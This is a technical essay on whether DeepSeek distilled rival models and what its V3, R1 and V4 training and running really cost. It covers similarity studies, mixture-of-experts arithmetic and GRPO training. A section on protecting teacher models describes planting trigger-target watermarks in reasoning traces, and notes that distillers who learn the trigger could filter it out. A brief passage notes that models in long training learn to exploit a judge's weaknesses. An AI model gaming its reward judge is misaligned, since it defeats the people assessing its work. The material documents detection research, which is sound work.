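| Model | Average similarity to GPT-4o | Similarity on mathematics | Word-pair overlap |
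| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 4.31 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 4.34 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.14 | 4.40 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 4.13 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 4.40 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 | 4.13 | 0.233 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 4.31 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.11 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 | 4.13 | 0.216 |
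| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 3.73 | 0.213 |

V3's average similarity to GPT-4o is high, though both Qwen models score higher. On mathematics, which is closer to the capabilities in dispute, V3 is no more like GPT-4o than Claude or Doubao are, and Lee and colleagues consider those two among the least distilled models. V3's lead over them comes from the two sets of general prompts, where it averages about 4.09 and Claude about 3.55. V3 doesn't stand out on the word-pair measure either, whereas Phi-4 overlaps with GPT-4o even more than OpenAI's own earlier version of GPT-4o does.

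R1's similarity score can't be read as a degree of distillation, though it looks more damning. Lee and colleagues compared reasoning models' answers to mathematics problems with those of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. R1 scored 4.68, level with OpenAI's o1-mini and above the December 2024 version of o1, at 4.50. But Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 scored 4.43. When the researchers used R1 as the reference, the small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had openly trained on R1's outputs scored only 3.24 to 3.78, lower than the Google model had scored against o1-preview. OpenAI also hid o1-preview's reasoning traces, so the comparison can't show whether R1 reasons in the same way.

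Lee and colleagues checked that training on a teacher raises the similarity score. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data for three passes, and its similarity on general questions rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. This shows that distillation produces similarity, but two companies can also reach similar answers by using the same public data or by rewarding the same qualities in post-training, so similarity alone doesn't prove distillation.

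### Comparisons of style

Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers to tell apart texts written by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and attributed a text to a model family only when all three classifiers agreed. They attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models, and the classifiers disagreed on nearly all the rest. The researchers work for Copyleaks, which sells detection software.

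The classifiers could choose only among those four families, so the result means that R1's writing resembled that of OpenAI's models more than that of the other three families. The method's very low error rate applies only to texts written by one of the four. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, so the method missed a model that Lee and colleagues regard as a known case of GPT distillation.

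Which model DeepSeek's output most resembles also depends on the method used to compare them. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* that DeepSeek's output was most similar to that of Gemini and Claude, not GPT. A classifier described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* could tell ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek apart with 97% accuracy, so DeepSeek had a recognisable style of its own.

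The best stylistic evidence of distillation comes from Mansour and Heckel's *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024). They gave several models prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection for fine-tuning, and trained a small classifier to tell each pair of models apart. It was wrong 48.7% of the time for V3 and GPT-4o, almost the same as guessing, but separated every other pair relatively well. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time for V3 and GPT-4o. Both classifiers told the two models apart much more easily on prompts from two other public collections.

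The difference between collections suggests that V3 did not merely pick up ChatGPT's manner from the web, since the resemblance should then be about as strong whatever the prompts. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test the effect of such training, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 30,000 such answers and tried it on new prompts. The stronger classifier's error rate in telling the Qwen model from GPT-4o rose from 2.6% to 20.2%, compared with 30% for V3. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o's answers reached V3's fine-tuning data, although someone other than DeepSeek may have generated and published them.

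DeepSeek's style isn't evidence that other companies' models contributed much. At the answer lengths in that experiment, 30,000 answers come to roughly 15 million tokens, or less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. If so little text can change a model's style this much, we can't tell from DeepSeek's style whether it used 15 million tokens of other models' answers or 15 billion.

Sam Paech maintains EQ-Bench, a site that includes a creative-writing test for language models. He compares the words and phrases that each model overuses in fiction, then uses bioinformatics software to arrange the models in a family tree. Breunig (2025), in *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry*, reported that R1's May 2025 update had moved it from near OpenAI's models to near Google's. Paech inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic data.

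Web text explains a sudden shift between two versions of one model less well than it explains a constant resemblance. The shift also fits the American agencies' later claim that DeepSeek had targeted preview versions of Gemini 2.5. But software that builds a family tree will place every model near some other, even if the two are unrelated. Breunig also noted that models from different companies are becoming more alike, to the point that many now name fantasy characters "Elara".

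None of these comparisons measures ability, and a model's style can change without much else changing. In the LessWrong experiment, a large Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude's answers claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its replies. But in all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude hedged. A developer could also have a teacher model's solutions rewritten in another style, which would remove most stylistic traces but keep the mathematics.

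### Marks placed in the teacher's answers

A provider can get much better evidence by hiding a watermark, a pattern that no model would produce by chance, in its answers. It can then check whether the suspected student has learned the pattern.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning traces. A second model rewrote the teacher's traces and inserted a statement linking an arbitrary trigger to an arbitrary target into 10% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the traces and queried them to see whether the trigger made them produce the target. They repeated this check 100 times for each model.

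With five queries per check, they detected the watermark every time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% of the time in a Qwen model and 55% of the time in a smaller Llama. With 20 queries, they detected it at least 99% of the time in all three. When they tested models that had not trained on the teacher's traces, they got no false alarms, except for a 2% rate in the largest model with 20 queries. An older method, which marks text by swapping synonyms, also detected most student models with five queries, but it falsely flagged more than three quarters of the models that had not trained on the traces.

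The watermark remained detectable when the distiller paraphrased the traces or deleted the text around every equals sign. Both measures made the student model worse at mathematics.

Behaviour can also serve as a watermark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to end its answers with a follow-up question, which it did 91% of the time. Students from three model families, trained on those answers, did the same at 45% to 89% of the teacher's rate, while students trained on ordinary answers did so less than 2% of the time. When only about a fifth of the training answers ended with a question, two of the families ended about 16% of their answers with one, and the third 32%. So even a deliberate mark gives only a rough idea of how much of a student's training text came from the teacher.

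Distillation would be harder to detect in DeepSeek's case than in these experiments. The students had at most 8 billion parameters and learned from a single teacher by supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's models are far larger, learn from many sources and go through extensive reinforcement learning, which could erase a mark. A model could also pick up a mark from the web if customers publish answers that contain it. A provider could avoid that problem by giving each suspect account its own mark. But providers can't mark text they have already sent, so the method can't settle what went into V3 or R1 unless OpenAI was marking its answers in 2024.

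Neither study tested a DeepSeek model as a suspected student, though Ma and colleagues used a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as their teacher. Anthropic's published case against DeepSeek relies on account records, not on a watermark found in a DeepSeek model. A company that had marked its answers could run the test privately and would have a reason to keep a positive result quiet, because distillers who learned the trigger would know what to filter out.

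## What DeepSeek's engineering papers explain about its costs

Access records and writing style can't show how much DeepSeek saved by learning from other companies' models. The price of a training run is easier to examine because it depends on how much text a developer processes, not on who wrote it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the length of V3's final run in chip-hours and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H800 chip. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. It computes as fast as the better-known H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly.

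| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

### Checking the hours

The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token allows two for the model's prediction and about four for working out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

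$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Dividing by the hours of pre-training gives the speed of each chip:

$$\frac{3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}}{2.664\times10^{6}\ \text{hours}\times 3600\ \text{s/hour}} \approx 3.4\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second},$$

or about 340 trillion operations per second.

This is a plausible speed. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), most of them DeepSeek engineers, reported 385 trillion operations per second, 39% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The six-operations rule gives a lower number because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. Zhao and colleagues include them and count 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion. With their count, the same division gives 386 trillion operations per second. They also recorded a training rate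 of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, about 0.1% more than DeepSeek's reported figure.

All of these figures come from DeepSeek, and they could agree with each other even if they were invented. But anyone can count the active parameters in the released weights, and DeepSeek would have had to hide a great deal of training for pre-training not to have been low-cost. Twice as many tokens would have raised the cost of pre-training to only about $10.7 million.

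Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated about the same number of operations and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs. If anything, the run looked expensive, because Epoch estimated that the chips reached only 23% of their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch assumed a slower H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. With the faster chip, the figure would be about 17%.

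V3's chip-hours therefore follow from its size, its token count and an ordinary chip speed. A chip takes as long to process a token from GPT-4o as one from a textbook, so distillation can only increase how much the model learns from each token, not lower the cost of processing it.

### Mixture of experts

V3 needs few operations per token mainly because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced that network with 257 much smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token.

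Inside a layer, a token is a vector $u$ of 7,168 numbers. Each expert $i$ has a learned vector $e_i$, and the router computes a score $s_i = \sigma(u \cdot e_i)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The router keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum to get the weights $g_i$. The layer's output is then

$$u' = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} g_i\,E_i(u).$$

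Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so a layer stores about 11 billion parameters but uses only 0.4 billion for each token. By Epoch's count, the experts that the router chooses among hold 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues compared V3 with two dense models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The last column concerns attention.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training operations per token | Stored memory per token of text |
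| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token as V3. Training a model of Llama's design on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, at V3's speed and price, would have cost about $52 million. The real difference is smaller, because a dense model doesn't have to move tokens between experts on different chips and usually runs closer to the chips' peak speed. It is still by far the largest saving in DeepSeek's papers.

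Judging by DeepSeek's tests of the two base models, V3 gained about the same general knowledge as Llama from a tenth of the computing per token. Llama predicted a standard collection of text slightly better, at 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548, and the two were level on trivia questions. V3 led by 61.6 to 49.0 on a mathematics test and by 65.2 to 54.9 on a programming test. Those leads probably owe more to the training text, because DeepSeek had raised the share of both subjects. Text from other companies' models could have helped there.

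The saving depends on the router spreading tokens evenly. Otherwise, some chips sit idle while others are overloaded. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the loss, but this makes the model learn slightly less well. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. During training, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

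To test this, DeepSeek trained two versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on the same 578 billion tokens. The new method raised the score on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5 and on programming from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a point. In a similar pair of runs, training the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one raised its programming score from 44.5 to 53.7. DeepSeek reported only one run per version, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. But a better teacher can't explain them, because the two versions in each pair learned from the same text.

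### Latent attention

When a model generates a new token, it uses attention to draw on the earlier ones. For each earlier token it needs a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. The model caches these to avoid recomputing them. V3's attention has 128 parallel heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, so an ordinary cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

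Multi-head latent attention stores a single compressed vector $c$ instead:

$$c = W^{D} h, \qquad k = W^{K} c, \qquad v = W^{V} c.$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and the three matrices $W$ are learned. The vector $c$ has 512 numbers, from which the model can recover the keys $k$ and values $v$ for all 128 heads. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position. At two bytes each, 576 numbers in each of 61 layers take up 70,272 bytes, the figure Zhao and colleagues give.

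Other developers already shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values, which keeps Llama's at 516 KB per token instead of several megabytes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache needs 9 gigabytes and Llama's needs 66, which is most of the 80 gigabytes on an H800. V3's smaller cache lets a company serve more users on each chip.

This saving lowers the cost of running the model but does little to lower the cost of training it. In exchange, latent attention needs more arithmetic when the model generates text. According to Epoch, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

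### 8-bit training

Developers have mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed and also saves memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so the numbers have to be rescaled to fit. Developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers together, and a single extreme value can then push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek instead rescaled the signals passing through the network in groups of 128 and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128, so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

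The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up thousands of 8-bit products, and the error reached nearly 2% in a preliminary test. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip every 128 products. They kept attention, the router and a few other sensitive components at higher precision.

In trials on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, the loss from 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. The doubling in speed is a theoretical maximum, and V3 probably gained much less. Its 385 trillion operations per second is well below even the chip's 16-bit peak, so multiplication speed wasn't the only limit on the run's speed.

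8-bit training may not have given DeepSeek an advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic either. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American laboratories had used it for some time. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no open model of this size had used 8-bit training before.

### Overlapped communication

DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel to their experts and back. By the company's account, this traffic takes about as long as the computing. If the chips had to finish one before starting the other, they would compute only about half the time. The H800's slow links make the problem worse. By Epoch's deliberately pessimistic estimate, just sending tokens to their experts would have taken 11 days of V3's 55-day run, and all the traffic together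 could have taken longer than the run.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch of text moving forward through the model with another moving backward. While one batch's data travels between chips, the chips compute on the other. The router also sends each token to at most four servers, and 20 of the 132 processors on each chip handle the traffic. DeepSeek described the overlap as nearly complete, which would cut the run's time by close to half compared with no overlap. Zhao and colleagues found that chips still waited during gaps in the schedule, which took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.93-second training step.

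### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek itself wrote that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. Much of the criticism targets people who used the figure as the cost of building such a model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argued that no one should use it to estimate what frontier models cost. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a summary of the company's papers, lists the costs sceptics found missing: salaries, data acquisition and labelling, failed runs, and other research and development.

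The twelve largest test runs in the V3 report tried out load balancing, two-token prediction and 8-bit arithmetic on smaller models. By the six-operations rule, they used about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. At the same speed and price, they would add roughly $1 million to the cost. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many other experiments it ran.

V3's cost table also leaves out the cost of training a teacher model. V3's post-training took only $10,000 of chip time, partly because DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on reasoning examples from an internal model of the R1 series. Distillation did make V3's reported cost smaller, but in this documented case the teacher was DeepSeek's own model.

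Patel and colleagues made the best outside estimate of DeepSeek's company-wide costs, about $1.6 billion for servers and another $944 million to operate them. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. They put the staff at about 150 and reported that the company allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. These totals can't be read as the cost of V3, because the same chips were also used to serve customers, run experiments, train other models and do work for the hedge fund. At the average of $32,000 per chip that the server estimate implies, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $66 million to buy.

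Critics sometimes exaggerate DeepSeek's advantage by comparing the cost of its final training run with an American company's entire budget. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which would make V3 several times cheaper to train, rather than hundreds of times. Some of that gap was to be expected, because estimates they cite suggest that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three-quarters each year. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, to which people often compared it. On that trend, a developer matching GPT-4o by then would have needed less than half the computing.

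### R1 and V4

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. It later reported that this added training cost $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. Epoch had earlier estimated about $1 million from the number of training steps and the length of the answers, but warned that its assumption about batch size could make the estimate too high by a factor of two. Using DeepSeek's figure, V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million. The $294,000 covers only turning an existing model into a reasoning model, not building one from scratch.

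Post-training has since become a larger share of DeepSeek's training costs. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pre-training cost on post-training, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For V3, the share was 0.2%. Distillation could therefore save more computing now, because a teacher's answers are most useful in post-training.

The same sum for the two V4 models gives the following. The last column assumes V3's chip speed and rental price.

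| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Operations | Illustrative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $15.7 million |

The V4 costs are only illustrations. In its account of V4's infrastructure, *DeepSeek-V4* describes tests of the company's communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but it doesn't name the chips that trained the model. Without knowing the chip, outsiders can't check V4's training hours as they can V3's.

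DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, months after V4's release. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the next model as the one that could extend DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei from running models to training them.

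By this calculation, V4-Flash's pre-training took a quarter fewer operations than V3's. Yet its base version beat that of V3.2, which descends from V3 and had further training, on most of DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek had changed the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), more than doubled the number of tokens, and may also have improved the text. If other companies' models did contribute a great deal to V4-Flash, they would have increased how much it learned from each operation, not reduced what each operation cost.

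### The cost of running the models

Epoch recorded a price of $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for OpenAI's o1, and attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margin. Epoch thought DeepSeek was charging close to its costs, while Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was making no money.

Later figures suggest that DeepSeek had more room between its chip costs and its prices than that. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each of DeepSeek's H800s produced an average of 1,850 output tokens per second. That is 6.7 million tokens an hour, or $0.30 of chip time per million tokens at the usual $2 per chip-hour. R1's price was about seven times that. This estimate leaves out input processing, idle chips, free users and staff, so it doesn't measure DeepSeek's profit. It shows that the chip cost was low enough to allow a low price without a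 subsidy, and that the price gap with o1 is poor evidence about how either company trained its model.

DeepSeek's next large saving was for long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text of $L$ tokens takes a number of comparisons proportional to $L^2$. Twice the length means four times the work. V3.2 uses sparse attention, which has two steps. First, a small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token $s$ a score for its relevance to the current token $t$:

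$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\; q_{t,j}\cdot k_s).$$

The vectors $q_{t,j}$ and weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the current token, $k_s$ comes from the earlier token, and $j$ runs over the indexer's few heads. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one in 64 at the end of a 131,072-token text.

DeepSeek trained the indexer by a kind of distillation within a single model. The indexer learned to match how the model's full attention distributed its weight over earlier tokens, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as logit distillation. This took 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to using only the selected tokens. A rival model's answers could not have provided the training signal for the indexer, because paying customers never see a model's attention weights.

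The saving doesn't seem to have reduced quality much. DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with its predecessor, which had full attention and the same post-training strategy. The two performed similarly on DeepSeek's own tests. On an outside test of long texts, with questions that DeepSeek hadn't seen, the sparse version scored four points higher.

The indexer still scores every earlier token, though, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this becomes a significant share of attention's computation at long lengths, and proposes reusing one layer's selections in others. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests of such reuse on V3.2. With an eighth of the indexers, the model's scores on three long-text benchmarks didn't change significantly. With one in 32, scores fell on all three, by nearly 30 points on the worst affected,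 but retraining the remaining indexers reduced that loss to about five points. DeepSeek's original design therefore included a good deal of computation that could be removed.

V4 goes further by shrinking the cache. Some of its layers merge the entries for every few neighbouring tokens into one, and the indexer chooses among the merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the merged entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, because nearby text usually matters most. DeepSeek stores most of the cache in an 8-bit format, which nearly halves its size.

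DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. These savings apply to very long texts, such as the records of an agent that has worked for hours. In a short chat, where attention is a small part of the work, V4-Pro should need about a third more operations per token than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion.

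DeepSeek also measured a saving that doesn't depend on length. For V4, it divided the experts into small groups so the chips can compute on one group while data for the next is still arriving. In general use, the mixture-of-experts part of the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did on strong software without the technique.

### What another company's outputs could add

None of these methods requires a teacher model from outside DeepSeek. Engineers can't learn from a rival model's answers how to compress a cache or schedule traffic between chips, except by asking a chatbot for help with code.

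Outside text could still help a small model replace a large one, and V4's two sizes suggest how much computing that would save. V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so a user who can accept V4-Flash saves up to about three quarters of the computing per token. The saving on a whole task may be smaller, because DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash needs a larger thinking budget to reach comparable results on reasoning problems. If V4-Flash wrote twice as many tokens as V4-Pro, its 3.8-fold advantage would fall to 1.9-fold. V4-Flash also trails V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks. Even where V4-Flash is good enough, its ability may have come from one of DeepSeek's own specialist models rather than from outside text.

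### Confirmation and adoption

Outsiders can check DeepSeek's running costs more directly than its training costs because the company publishes its models' weights and much of its software. They can run V3 and see how many experts it activates and how much memory its cache takes. Zhao and colleagues mention that a free program runs the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, which would be impossible if V3 used all 671 billion parameters for each token. Other researchers' experiments with V3.2's indexer are a further check, since they could hardly have trimmed a component that didn't work as described.

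Chinese developers have adopted at least some of DeepSeek's ideas. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes the LongCat team's own method, cites DeepSeek's design. Shan and Patel reported in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek has also released support for Huawei's chips in five of its own software libraries and in TileLang, a programming language from a separate project. Adoption in America is harder to trace because the leading companies there don't publish their architectures. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that latent attention had drawn the interest of many leading American laboratories. They expected those laboratories to almost immediately copy any improvement DeepSeek published.

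DeepSeek has also borrowed openly from others' work. Earlier published work inspired its two-token prediction, and outside researchers developed Muon, the new optimiser in V4. In early 2025, Epoch's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. If so, its engineering explains how it could train V3 for about $5.6 million, but other companies may have been able to do the same.

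## How DeepSeek says its models learned to reason

DeepSeek's engineering explains why its models are cheap to train and run, but not how they learned to solve hard mathematics problems. People most often accuse DeepSeek of copying this ability, because R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek says its model learned it by trial and error. The company described the method in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September.

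### R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first fine-tuning it on example answers. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave it no advice on how to reason.

A program could check the answer to every training problem, for instance by comparing it with a reference answer. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The model got a separate, equally weighted reward for using the tags. The program did not assess the quality of the reasoning.

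DeepSeek avoided using a language model as the judge at this stage because a model in long training tends to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. R1-Zero's recipe therefore doesn't include a stronger model to write out reasoning or grade answers, two uses of Claude that Anthropic later reported. A rival's model could still have supplied problems or reference answers. DeepSeek probably had little need for this in mathematics, because it used 26,000 exam and competition questions, and such questions usually have published answers.

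### Group-relative scoring

DeepSeek turned these rewards into training with an algorithm of its own, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers use the tags correctly, the reward for tags adds the same amount to each total and doesn't change the advantages.

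| Right answers out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard problem, but the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. The base model therefore has to solve some problems by luck before it can improve. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers per problem, and at the start of training the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition. If every problem were equally difficult for it, 93% of groups would contain at least one right answer. Difficulty varies, so many groups on the hardest problems would contain none, but the model had plenty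 of right answers to learn from.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one step. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the updated model's probability of writing answer $i$, divided by the probability when the model actually wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range. The last term penalises the model $\pi$ for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the copy every 400 steps, so over the whole run the model could move a long way from V3.

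The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. At one point it began to use the word "wait" far more often, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

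Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, so R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. That is about 35 times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Answers bought from a rival could not have replaced these, because GRPO improves a model by comparing the model's own attempts.

The scores are better evidence of learning than the length of the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the original form of GRPO encourages long wrong answers because it divides each answer's effect on training by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized ten times as much per token as one of 10,000. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before.

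### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a product, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, which it says came from R1-Zero. R1-Zero attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept the traces that were readable and led to the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and humans checked the results. DeepSeek says V3 polished the traces.

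The second stage was reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then had the resulting model answer a large set of problems and did another round of fine-tuning on about 600,000 of the correct answers, along with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, partly for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek did need trained reward models to score those two qualities, and it trained the one for helpfulness on pairs of answers ranked by V3.

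Guo and colleagues reported scores after each stage.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1,444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on the starting traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1,534 |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1,687 |
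| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1,746 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2,029 |

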